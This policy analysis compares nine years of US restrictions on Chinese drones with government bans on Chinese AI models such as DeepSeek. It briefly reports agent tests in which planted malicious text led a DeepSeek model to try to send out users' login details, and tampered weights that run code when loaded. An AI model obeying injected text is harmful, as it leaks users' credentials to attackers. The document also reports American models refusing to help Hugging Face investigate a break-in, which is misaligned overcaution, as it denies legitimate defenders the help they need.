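# What national-security restrictions on foreign drones predict for bans on foreign AI models

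## Drones, AI models and the kinds of government ban

The United States has restricted Chinese-made drones in steps since 2017. The Army stopped using them first, and other federal agencies and their contractors followed. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, stopped approving new foreign-made drone models for any buyer. Governments have now begun to restrict Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) models too, and some American legislators treat the drone restrictions as a guide.

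The fullest statement of that view is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November 2026 with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The two chairmen, both Republicans, describe a pattern in which a foreign product enters the market at a price American firms cannot match, spreads because it works, and prompts Washington to act only once it is everywhere. Their two past examples are the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove, and the drones of the Chinese company DJI. "In each case, the warning came early," they write, and they believe AI is now going the same way.

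What we can predict about bans on Chinese AI models from nine years of restrictions on Chinese drones depends on how similar the two products are and on the kind of ban, because the word "ban" covers measures that have little in common.

### DJI and its hold on the market

DJI (Da-Jiang Innovations) is a drone manufacturer based in Shenzhen. Wang Tao founded it in 2006 in a student dormitory, according to Daxue Consulting's *DJI in China*. It makes small camera drones for hobbyists and larger aircraft for farms, builders, police forces and utilities. Estimates of its market share vary with how the market is defined. CKGSB, a Chinese business school, cites industry figures that give DJI over 70% of the world's consumer market and the United States about a third of world demand. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),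 gives DJI a reported share of around 90% of the global commercial market for small drones.

The number that appears most often in the American debate is higher still. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* quotes it from research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which DJI made more than 96% of the drones that sensors detected. Skydio, the best-known American maker, had slightly more than 1%. DroneXL (2026), a trade site critical of the ban, points out that the sensors stood at 64 locations and could not register aircraft that broadcast no identification signal, such as many home-built ones. It puts DJI's share of sales at between 76% and 90%. ASSURE, the university alliance behind the research, also describes its sensor network as a system that collects data on DJI aircraft. If that design carried over into the newer study, the count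 would overstate DJI's share. Small consumer models, which Skydio does not make, dominate the detections, so the gap between the two firms is probably narrower among police forces and utilities. Still, most American drone pilots fly a DJI, and no domestic firm sells on anything like the same scale.

### What a drone sends and receives

A radio link carries commands from the pilot's controller to the drone and sends back video and readings such as position and battery level. Most drones in the United States must also broadcast an identification signal, called Remote ID, which anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up. The ASSURE sensors record a drone's serial number, location, altitude and speed, and the pilot's position. Neither signal needs the internet, and neither by itself sends anything to the manufacturer.

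A drone's manufacturer can get access to its data through the pilot's phone. Many pilots fly with the manufacturer's app, on a phone or tablet connected to the controller. The app logs each flight and may hold photographs and video, and the phone has its own internet connection. CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, therefore warns about data transfer between a drone and connected devices, including controllers, smartphones and docking stations.

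Firmware, the software that runs the aircraft, also comes from the manufacturer. Updates to the firmware and the app repair faults, but they also let the maker alter a product it sold years ago. *The Legal Aspects of Banning Chinese Drone Technology* (Corn, 2021) reports that the security firm GRIMM examined one of DJI's Android apps and found that DJI could push updates straight to a user's phone, a deliberate design feature that broke the rules of Google's app store. The finding does not establish that DJI used this capability to spy, and the company denies any wrongdoing.

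The owner can see everything the drone collects, people within radio range can see where the drone and its pilot are, and DJI can see whatever the app sends it. If the owner keeps the phone offline, the app can't send DJI anything, but the owner also gives up the updates.

### Three ways to use a foreign AI model

An AI model of the kind now in dispute is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Software uses them to turn a user's text, the prompt, into a response. The file transmits nothing on its own. Who sees the prompts depends on whose computer runs the model, and there are three possibilities.

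When people use a model through the maker's own app or API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), every prompt goes to the developer. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. It uses their input to train its technology, and it may share data with public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. The policy does not cover apps that outside developers build on DeepSeek's platform, so a person using such an app may be sending prompts to DeepSeek under another company's privacy notice, or under none. The maker of a hosted model can also change it or switch it off at any time. Khawam (2026) describes an American example in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026 the Commerce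 Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

**The same weights on a domestic company's servers.** Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone may then run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud business would offer models from the Chinese families DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM, Kimi and Qwen. Customers' prompts go to Amazon. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which Amazon keeps prompts and responses and its staff may read them, but the model's developer receives nothing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the developer also receives none of the material Amazon retains to catch misuse, some of which may be stored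 outside the customer's region. Users must still trust the company that handles their prompts, but that company is now American and subject to American law.

**Weights on the user's own machines.** Users who run a model on their own machines need not share data with any outside company. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) describes how Hugging Face, an American AI company, responded to a break-in in July 2026. Leading American models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and kept its sensitive data in-house.

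Companies also use these arrangements for ordinary business. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models assist in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb told the House investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. This is a large concession, because the argument about drones centred on that flow of data.

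Running a model's weights locally does not remove every risk. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis separates the risks that come from the developer's servers from those that come with the file. He cites tests in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the weights locally and used the models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as reading and sending email. In simulated environments, malicious text planted in an agent's material led one DeepSeek model to try to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models tested. Data can leave a private machine in this way, but it goes to whoever planted the text, who need not be connected to the model's maker. Christakis also cites researchers who found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official weights for its R1 model, but did find versions modified by third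 parties that could run arbitrary code as soon as a user loaded them.

A downloaded model gives its maker less access than a drone does because it has no app reporting back and no update channel, so a government that fears data reaching Beijing has less to fear from it. It is also much harder to find. A drone has a serial number and broadcasts its position, but the House committees note that a model can be renamed and built into other products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

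### The forms of restriction, from advice to a market-wide ban

The mildest measure is non-binding advice. The Department of Homeland Security warned American companies about Chinese drones in 2019. For AI, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation that would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American ones. Advice can still influence cautious companies, and it costs the government almost nothing.

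The next kind of ban covers government devices or government use, with an agency telling its own staff what they may not operate. The Army did this with Chinese drones, and the Interior Department grounded its entire DJI fleet even though, as Corn notes, DJI had built models to meet that department's security requirements. Governments including those in Washington and Canberra have banned DeepSeek on official devices. Such a rule doesn't cover employees' private phones and, if it names only the app, doesn't cover the same weights on a domestic server.

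A procurement ban goes further because it can bind contractors and grant recipients, so a federal rule can determine what a county sheriff buys. Corn reads the limits on drone grants as aimed at those state and local users. Congress later barred defence contractors from operating drones from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Inman, Roberson and colleagues (2025), in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. These rules do not bind a company that sells nothing to the government.

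A ban in critical infrastructure is the first kind of ban that binds private firms because of what they do, whether or not they hold a federal contract. It might cover power grids, water systems or banks. In *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the news site ChinaTechNews reports that the two House chairmen want restrictions on Chinese models in both critical infrastructure and federal contract work.

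The chairmen also want a standard that would let buyers identify the model underneath a product. The standard could be voluntary. A compulsory standard would be hard to place in a ranking by reach, because it could apply to every seller in the country without forbidding anything. Identification matters for AI because an operator who does not know which model a supplier uses cannot obey a ban on it. This is less of a problem with drones, since a buyer can usually tell who made one by looking at it.

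A market-wide ban also stops private buyers, and there are two levels of strictness. In December 2025 the FCC restricted new products by adding foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it judges an unacceptable national-security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get the approval it needs for import or sale. Drone models that already had approval stayed on the market, and owners could keep flying the drones they had. But Inman and colleagues warn that a minor change to an existing model may need new approval, which might block updates.

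The stronger kind of ban also takes existing products off sale. The FCC adopted a procedure for this in October 2025 but had not used it against drones when Inman and colleagues wrote that December. Even that procedure would not make it illegal to fly a drone already in the country. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's AI service outright in early 2025, and Christakis reports that the ban was still in force a year later. The published weights are separate from the service, and anyone can run them without DeepSeek's servers.

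The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a foreign organisation, but not what they may buy from it. Readers often mistake it for a ban on the organisation's products. DJI was added in December 2020, and its drones stayed on sale in American shops. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is also on the list.

### How one precedent can support a forecast

People who argue from the drone record tend to treat two forecasts as one. The first is that governments will tighten rules on AI models in stages, as they did with drones. The second is about how those rules would affect users, domestic developers and security. One can accept the first forecast and still doubt the second.

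To predict from drone restrictions what governments will do about foreign AI models, the two cases need similar motives and similar legal tools, because officials with the same worry tend to choose the same remedy if they have the power to use it. To predict the consequences, the cases need similar legal tools, which determine who must stop using what, and similar costs of giving up the product. Where any of these differs, a single case is weak evidence.

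The motives for restricting Chinese drones and AI models overlap only in part. Both debates involve fear of Chinese access to American data and of dependence on suppliers who answer to Beijing. But the Trump administration also accuses Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, and the House committees worry that freely available weights give anyone hacking skills. Neither complaint has a close counterpart in the case against DJI. The motives in that case also varied. Corn points out that the Commerce Department listed DJI over its reported support for the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang, not over the security of its drones.

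The tools for banning drones carry over less well to AI models. The FCC could act against every new foreign drone because each one contains a radio that needs its approval, but a file of model weights contains no radio. A police force that gives up its DJI drones must buy others, while a company that gives up a free model mainly spends engineers' time on the change. The delivery firm DoorDash estimated this work at six months for one model inside a larger system.

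Huawei and DJI both ended up under wide restrictions, so a prediction based on those two cases was likely to favor wide restrictions too. Other cases from the same years had mixed results. Courts upheld a federal ban on the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, but early rulings went against the first Trump administration's attempts to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, mainly because the law it relied on protects personal communications and informational material. Corn doubted that this protection would help a drone maker. A chatbot seems more like these apps than a drone does.

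The two markets also differ. When restrictions on drones began to have an effect, DJI had most of the market and no American rival of comparable size. In AI, the most capable models are American. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, said in July 2026 that its newest model still trailed the strongest proprietary ones. The House committees see an American gap in open-weight models that businesses can download, adapt and afford.

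## How restrictions on Chinese drones grew, 2017 to 2026

### The military, 2017 to 2019

American soldiers were flying DJI drones before Washington had a policy on them. Units bought them off the shelf, outside the Army's formal programmes, and Army aviation engineers had cleared DJI products for flight more than 300 times. On August 2, 2017, Lieutenant General Joseph Anderson, the Army's deputy chief of staff for operations, ordered every unit to stop using the drones, uninstall the company's apps, remove batteries and storage cards, and put the aircraft aside until further notice. He gave cyber vulnerabilities as the reason and cited a classified study by the Army's research laboratory. The order applied only to the Army, so the other services, civilian agencies and private buyers could keep flying DJI drones.

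Almost ten months later, on May 23, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan suspended the purchase and use of all off-the-shelf commercial drones across the Pentagon, including American quadcopters as well as Chinese ones. The department's inspector general had found that it had no adequate way to check commercial drones for security flaws before buying them. The suspension was to last until the department had a plan to address the problem, though commanders with an urgent need could ask for a waiver.

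Congress then wrote a narrower ban into law. Section 848 of the defence act for 2020, which President Trump signed on December 20, 2019, bars the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China. It also covers drones made elsewhere that contain Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals (motorised mounts that steady a camera), or that depend on Chinese ground-control software. The secretary of defence can waive the ban case by case, and there are exceptions for testing, intelligence work and training against hostile drones. The section does not restrict private buyers or civilian agencies.

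The clause on parts caused manufacturers the most trouble, because almost every brand of small drone contained Chinese parts. To give military units drones they could buy, the Pentagon began in 2020 to publish a list of small drones it had vetted, called Blue UAS (for "uncrewed aircraft systems," the official term for drones and their controllers). In 2026, being on the list became one of the main ways for a drone to be exempted from the FCC's ban.

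### Civilian agencies, blacklists and states, 2019 to 2023

The Interior Department, which uses drones to map land, count wildlife and watch fires, was the first large civilian agency to stop routinely flying Chinese drones. Secretary David Bernhardt grounded its fleet of about 800 aircraft in October 2019 and confirmed the decision in a formal order on January 29, 2020. Nearly all the aircraft were made in China or contained Chinese parts. Pilots could still fly in emergencies such as wildfires, floods and searches for missing people. No law required the grounding, which applied only to the department and somewhat hindered its fire and survey work.

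Between 2020 and 2022, three U.S. departments blacklisted DJI, but none of the blacklists stopped Americans from buying its drones. On December 18, 2020, the Commerce Department added DJI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. In December 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in DJI's publicly traded securities, but this had little effect because DJI had never listed its shares. On October 5, 2022, the Pentagon added DJI to its list of Chinese military companies. At first this was little more than a public accusation, but Congress later attached a procurement ban to the list, and since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon can't contract directly with the companies on it. DJI denies that it belongs on the list and has challenged the designation in court.

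Several states moved faster than Congress. A 2021 Florida law required the state's Department of Management Services to list approved drone makers, and required public agencies to stop using drones from any other maker by January 1, 2023. The department's detailed rule, issued in April 2023, barred drones from China and other "countries of concern". The law covered police, fire services, schools and other local bodies even when they spent only local money, which no federal rule did at the time. It did not cover companies or hobbyists. Other states passed softer versions. Arkansas, for example, banned state purchases of Chinese and Russian drones in 2023 but gave agencies four years to retire the ones they had.

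### Congress reaches the rest of the government, then the market

Senators introduced the American Security Drone Act in 2019, and it became law on December 22, 2023, as part of the defence act for 2024. From that day federal agencies could not buy drones from companies based in China or controlled by the Chinese government. The act also covers companies on the Entity List, so Commerce's 2020 export decision now affected federal purchases.

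Congress delayed the stricter parts of the act by two years. From December 22, 2025, agencies could not operate these drones either, and nobody could spend federal contract or grant money on them. The act makes exceptions for firefighting, search and rescue, and some security and research work, and it expires after five years. A county sheriff could still fly a DJI drone bought with the county's own money.

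By then some members of Congress wanted restrictions that went beyond government purchasing. In September 2024 the House passed the Countering CCP Drones Act, which would have put DJI directly on the FCC's Covered List. The Senate did not take it up, and the two chambers compromised on section 1709 of the defence act for 2025, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. The section gave a national-security agency one year to judge whether equipment from DJI and from Autel, a smaller Chinese drone maker, posed an unacceptable risk.

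The compromise looked milder than the House bill, but it required the FCC to list the two companies if an agency found a risk or if no agency finished the security audit in time. The companies could avoid listing only if an agency found them safe, and no official had a duty to make that finding. Congress had therefore scheduled a near-certain ban a year in advance without voting that DJI was dangerous.

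DJI's American business had begun to shrink before that date. The company said in October 2024 that customs officers were holding some of its drones under the law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, an accusation it denied. Some of its later models never had a full American launch. Buyers in 2025 therefore had fewer DJI drones to choose from, although no federal rule yet prevented private sales.

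### How the FCC listing works

The law firm Wiley explains in *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025) that under a 2019 law, FCC staff may add something to the Covered List only when one of four outside sources has found that it poses an unacceptable risk. These sources include Congress and any executive-branch interagency body with suitable expertise. The White House convened such a body, which the FCC did not name, and it delivered its finding on December 21, 2025. The FCC changed the list the next day, one day before the section 1709 deadline.

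Until then the list had covered products from 12 named entities, all linked to China or Russia. The December entry was the first to cover a whole product category. Drone companies had expected action against DJI and Autel, but according to Wiley few had foreseen a bar on every foreign maker.

The new entry restricts drones by where they are made and by who makes them. The first rule bars any drone produced in a foreign country from getting a new equipment authorization, whatever its size or performance. It also covers foreign-made versions of what the entry calls critical components, which include flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, along with their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a part counts only if its maker designed it mainly for drones, so an ordinary camera is not covered. A foreign manufacturer can avoid this rule by moving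 production to the United States, though the FCC did not at first explain how much of the work has to happen there.

DJI and Autel can't take that route. Section 1709 covers their communications and video equipment wherever they make it, as well as equipment from their subsidiaries, affiliates, and partners in joint ventures, technology-sharing deals or licensing agreements. It would still apply if DJI built its drones in Ohio or licensed its designs to an American manufacturer. The section isn't limited to aircraft, so it also covers products such as DJI's handheld cameras.

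Officials gave security reasons for covering every country. The interagency body cited surveillance, data theft, weak supply chains and other threats to the homeland. In a fact sheet issued with the listing, the FCC (2025) pointed to the 2026 World Cup and other mass gatherings. These reasons fit a Chinese manufacturer much better than a French or Norwegian one. Industrial policy seems to explain much of the extra breadth, because the FCC also promised in the fact sheet to "Unleash American Drone Dominance", and the exemptions officials later offered mostly reward production in America. There was also a practical case for covering every country, since press reports had already described companies selling what looked like DJI products under other names. A rule based on where a drone is made covers those products without anyone having to prove who designed them.

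Older models stayed on sale because an FCC authorization remains valid until the agency acts against it. When the FCC first tied approvals to the Covered List in November 2022, it chose not to revoke earlier ones. In December 2025, it said retailers could continue to "sell, import, or market" models with existing approval (DroneXL, 2025).

The listing also barred changes to approved models, even the small ones that makers normally make without asking the FCC. A software update can count as such a change, so on its face the listing would have stopped DJI from fixing security flaws in hundreds of thousands of drones that Americans could still legally fly.

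### Exemptions, waivers and a withdrawn rule

The FCC removed that problem within a month. On January 21, 2026, its engineering office waived the rule for software and firmware updates that protect consumers, such as those that patch vulnerabilities or keep a drone working with new phones. The same month, the office revoked some approvals that DJI and Autel had obtained shortly before the listing, and told only the private bodies that process applications. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) describes both actions. As of late March, the FCC had not published which devices lost approval.

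The agency had already begun to let other foreign makers back in. On January 7, at the Pentagon's direction, it exempted everything on the Blue UAS list, as well as drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% of their parts by value made there. TV Technology's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs* lists the French drone maker Parrot and the parts makers Sony, Samsung and Panasonic among the companies that benefited. DJI was not among them. The December finding had declared all of this equipment an unacceptable risk, and the Pentagon reversed that for much of it within 17 days. The speed of the reversal suggests that the interagency body had not examined these products one by one.

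Makers outside the blanket exemptions can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. The FCC announced the first four on March 18, for SiFly, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge. According to Wiley, applicants need a plan to move production to the United States, but the FCC has not disclosed what the successful ones promised. In June the FCC also exempted toy drones.

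All the January exemptions and the first conditional approvals were due to expire at the end of 2026. On July 21 the Pentagon extended the exemptions to January 1, 2028, and removed the end date from conditional approvals for companies that keep to their production plans. A company that breaks its plan or lied in its application goes back on the list.

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, including its import, sale and use. Commerce used this power against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in 2024. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, it asked for comments on using the power against Chinese and Russian drones. The Trump administration drafted a rule and sent it for White House review, but Commerce withdrew the draft in January 2026, while Trump was preparing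 to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The timing of Commerce's withdrawal suggests a diplomatic motive, since Washington and Beijing had agreed a trade truce the previous autumn and the administration was holding back measures that might upset it. Commerce may also have dropped the rule because it would have overlapped with the FCC's, which had closed the market to new Chinese drone models a few weeks earlier. But Commerce could also have restricted online services, updates and continued use, which the FCC has left alone. Both motives may have played a part, and the withdrawal alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

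### The 2026 proposals to end sales of approved models

The FCC's October 2025 procedure for taking older products off sale bans importing or marketing a device but leaves its approval valid. The FCC first used the procedure on June 26, 2026, against older equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The order took effect on July 16, ten days after publication. FCC staff argued that longer notice would lead importers to rush in stock. The order did not cover drones, but DroneXL warned that the same procedure could be used against every approved DJI model in the country.

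Drones followed within weeks, when the FCC (2026) proposed on July 17 to end imports and sales of approved equipment from nine named companies. Eight of them, including Xtra, Cogito and Fikaxo, were suspected of selling hardware copies of DJI or Autel products under other names. The FCC sent these eight letters of inquiry between March and May and reports that none responded as directed. The ninth, XAG, makes agricultural drones in Guangdong under its own name. It asked for more time because it said Chinese export-control law might forbid it to answer two of the FCC's questions. The FCC replied that American law contains no such exception and froze the company's ability to seek approvals.

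DJI itself was not one of the nine, but four days later the FCC (2026) made a proposal that would take many DJI models off sale without naming the company. It covers foreign-made drones and parts that the agency calls "military-grade". A product needs only one of seven features to qualify:

- a takeoff weight of 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or more
- the ability to spray pesticides or similar substances
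- a thermal camera, which sees differences in heat
- LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light
- being a docking station, where a drone lands, recharges and takes off again unattended
- special design to incorporate a defence article
- special design for flying in swarms, which includes drones built for light shows

Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* calls this the FCC's first attempt to restrict drones by capability instead of by country or maker. But the restriction still depends on origin as well as capability. American-made drones with the same thermal cameras stay on sale, as do Blue UAS models, drones that meet the 65% rule and anything with a conditional approval. Federal agencies could still buy the forbidden models, and existing owners could keep flying theirs. The FCC argues that every foreign drone is already a risk under the December finding and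 that these features increase the risk. For example, a thermal camera can find people hidden in the dark, and a crop sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent.

Critics objected more to the definition of "military-grade" than to the principle. The law firm Pillsbury calls the definition extremely broad and expects it to cover purely commercial devices. Timm (2026), in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, compares it to laws that define an assault weapon by a list of frightening features, and points out that search teams, fire services and building inspectors depend on thermal cameras. Read literally, the wording on LiDAR would also cover consumer camera drones such as DJI's Air 3S, which uses a small laser sensor only to avoid obstacles. That is hard to reconcile with the FCC's tentative view that hobbyists are unlikely to own military-grade drones and that the economic effects would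 be small.

TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* counts sheriffs and farmers among the objectors, and reports that even Skydio, the American company with the most to gain, would not fully endorse the plan. People who file comments with a regulator mostly have something to lose, so the percentage is no guide to public opinion. Skydio's hesitation is more informative because it is harder to attribute to self-interest.

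On August 10, the FCC made one more proposal, against a single American company, Anzu Robotics. Anzu sells a drone assembled in Malaysia, and the FCC (2026) relies on public reports that it uses technology licensed from a company named in section 1709. Anzu had answered the agency's questions in a confidential filing. If the proposal succeeds, it will confirm that the section's language on partners covers a domestic firm whose drones are not made in a Chinese factory.

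The agency has also started to act against what it says are false claims of American production. In a fact sheet of July 21, seven months after the listing, the FCC (2026) announced proceedings to revoke two approvals held by Odyssey Robot, which it accuses of pretending to build its drone in the United States. Rules based on where a product is made give companies an incentive to lie about its origin.

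None of these proposals appears to have become final by early December 2026. The FCC (2026) took comments on the capability plan until September 2. Timm still wrote of "proposed regulations" on December 1, but this is weak evidence because magazine features can go to press long after they are written. The FCC suggested giving sellers 180 days after publication to stop, so even if it had adopted the plan the day comments closed, sales of approved thermal-camera drones would have remained lawful until March 2027. The long notice would also give importers time to build up stock, which the agency had wanted to prevent in June. It defended the delay by citing the much larger range of equipment involved.

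At the end of 2026, Americans could still fly any DJI drones they owned and buy already approved models if they could find them, but they could not buy new DJI models.

### Other governments

Most other governments that acted against Chinese drones restricted only their own use of them. Australia's defence force suspended its DJI aircraft in 2023 during a security audit. Japan told its ministries in 2020 to vet the drones they bought and replace risky ones, but did not restrict private buyers. India is the main exception. Since February 2022 it has banned imports of finished drones from any country, but not imports of parts. The United States is the only large market that has cut off new Chinese drone models on security grounds alone.

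### The pace and its causes

The intervals between the main American steps were uneven.

| Restriction | Date | Time since the previous row | What set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army use of DJI | August 2017 | | An Army memo |
| Pentagon use of any off-the-shelf drone | May 2018 | 10 months | An inspector general's finding |
| Pentagon use of Chinese drones and parts, by law | December 2019 | 19 months | The annual defence act |
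| Purchases by all federal agencies | December 2023 | 4 years | The annual defence act |
| New foreign models, for any buyer | December 2025 | 2 years | The one-year deadline in section 1709 |
| Sales of some approved models (proposed) | July 2026 | 7 months | The FCC's own choice |

The restrictions took more than eight years to grow from a ban on soldiers' use to a ban on new models for everyone. The slowest step was extending them from the Pentagon to the rest of the government, which required Congress to act. Drone bills that stalled on their own passed once legislators attached them to the annual defence act. Congress has to finish that act every year and usually does so in December, which is why so many of the dates above fall in that month.

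Laws fixed the dates of two steps in advance. The American Security Drone Act's ban on operating Chinese drones and spending federal money on them began on December 22, 2025. The FCC's listing of DJI and Autel was due by December 23 and came a day early, so the deadline probably explains its timing. The deadline does not explain the bar on all other foreign drones, which Congress had not asked for, and the later proposals had no deadline. Once the FCC had a list and a procedure, its staff could extend the restrictions without another vote, and the gap between steps fell from years to months.

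The US government also reused existing lists for new purposes. The Entity List controls exports, but Congress used it to decide what agencies could buy. Drones on the Blue UAS list, which was made for military buyers, were later exempted from a civilian sales ban. Blacklisting an AI developer can therefore matter a good deal later, even if it has little immediate effect.

The restrictions grew under the first Trump administration, under Biden, and under Trump again. The only visible concession to diplomacy came in January 2026, when Commerce withdrew its draft rule, and it undid nothing already in force. The administration also chose not to spare DJI in 2025, although section 1709 allowed a national-security agency to clear the company. Still, a deadline set in law is harder to trade away than a draft rule, which a department can withdraw quickly. This difference matters for AI because the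 Commerce power behind the withdrawn draft covers software.

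## Where restrictions on foreign AI models stand

Governments began restricting Chinese AI models in late January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot rose to the top of the American app charts. Almost two years later, many bar their staff from using the chatbot, and Italy's privacy regulator bans it nationwide. American federal agencies may not buy or run DeepSeek's products, but a private company that sells nothing to the government may use any Chinese model.

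### Privacy regulators and the DeepSeek service

Italy acted first. On January 28, 2025, its data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. The two Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case over how poorly DeepSeek warned users about false answers, and closed it in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. Christakis found that the Garante's order was still in force a year after it was issued.

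South Korea's privacy commission suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app on February 15, 2025, though people who already had it could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28. This is the only one of the main 2025 measures that a government is known to have lifted.

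In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending Germans' data to China and asked it in May 2025 to stop the transfers or withdraw its apps. When it did neither, she reported the apps to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires the companies to review such reports but lets them decide whether to remove the apps, and neither is known to have done so.

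These actions apply to DeepSeek's own service, not to its published weights. The company can also get them lifted. DeepSeek returned to South Korea's app stores by changing how it handled data, but DJI and Autel can't escape the American drone rules that way.

### Bans on official devices

Most of the other early measures covered only what public employees could use at work. The US Navy went further in late January 2025, telling its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or privately. NASA blocked it about a week later, and parts of the Commerce Department followed in March.

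The states acted just as quickly. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia did the same in the second week of February. Virginia's order covers state employees and contract staff. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), it bans downloading or using the AI on state equipment, and bans everyone, including visitors, from doing so over a state wireless network. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists the governor's reasons. Some concern China, such as the risk that its government could read user data. Others, such as how easily users could trick the model into bypassing its safeguards, also apply to American models.

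Legislators took the lead in Georgia and Kansas, with bills that covered DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models. Kansas enacted its bill that spring. Florida's drone law had gone further by binding police forces, schools and other local bodies, but it came four years after the Army's first drone ban, whereas states followed the Navy on AI within days.

Abroad, Taiwan adopted one of the broadest of these bans at the end of January 2025, covering government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure. On February 4, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal agencies to remove all DeepSeek products from their systems, though the order did not bind government-owned corporations such as Australia Post. Canada restricted the app on government mobile devices the same week, several South Korean ministries blocked it on their networks, and the Czech government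 barred it from state administration in July. None of these governments is known to have reversed its ban, including South Korea's ministries, even though the country's privacy commission let the app become available to the public again. A privacy regulator has to name a breach that the company can fix, but a government choosing its own software can reject DeepSeek because it distrusts Chinese suppliers, and the company cannot change its nationality.

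The 2026 defence act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. Contractors may not use that AI in their work for the department. The law also restricts DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national-security systems. House Republicans asked the Pentagon that month to add DeepSeek and 16 other firms to its list of Chinese military companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Tencent, whose products include AI models, had been on the list since January 2025.

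### What Washington considered in 2026

American policy in 2025 focused mostly on one company's app. In 2026, attention shifted to Chinese open-weight models in general and to the private companies that use them.

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused firms based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models through distillation. The accusation came a month before a trip to Beijing on which Trump hoped to win economic concessions (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier in the year.

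Six days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened their investigation. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, whose Composer 2 coding model reportedly started from an open-weight Moonshot model. The letter to Anysphere cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. DoorDash received a letter in July.

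The letters' tone softened over time. In April the chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state. By July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they acknowledged that such models offer low cost, customisation and an alternative to a few proprietary suppliers. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses. The investigation's November report likewise focuses its proposed restrictions on critical infrastructure and federal contract work.

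The administration was having its own argument, which Axios described in July. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options that officials had explored:

- adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, which the Commerce Department examined in 2025
- public warnings to businesses from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director
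- an executive order making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers

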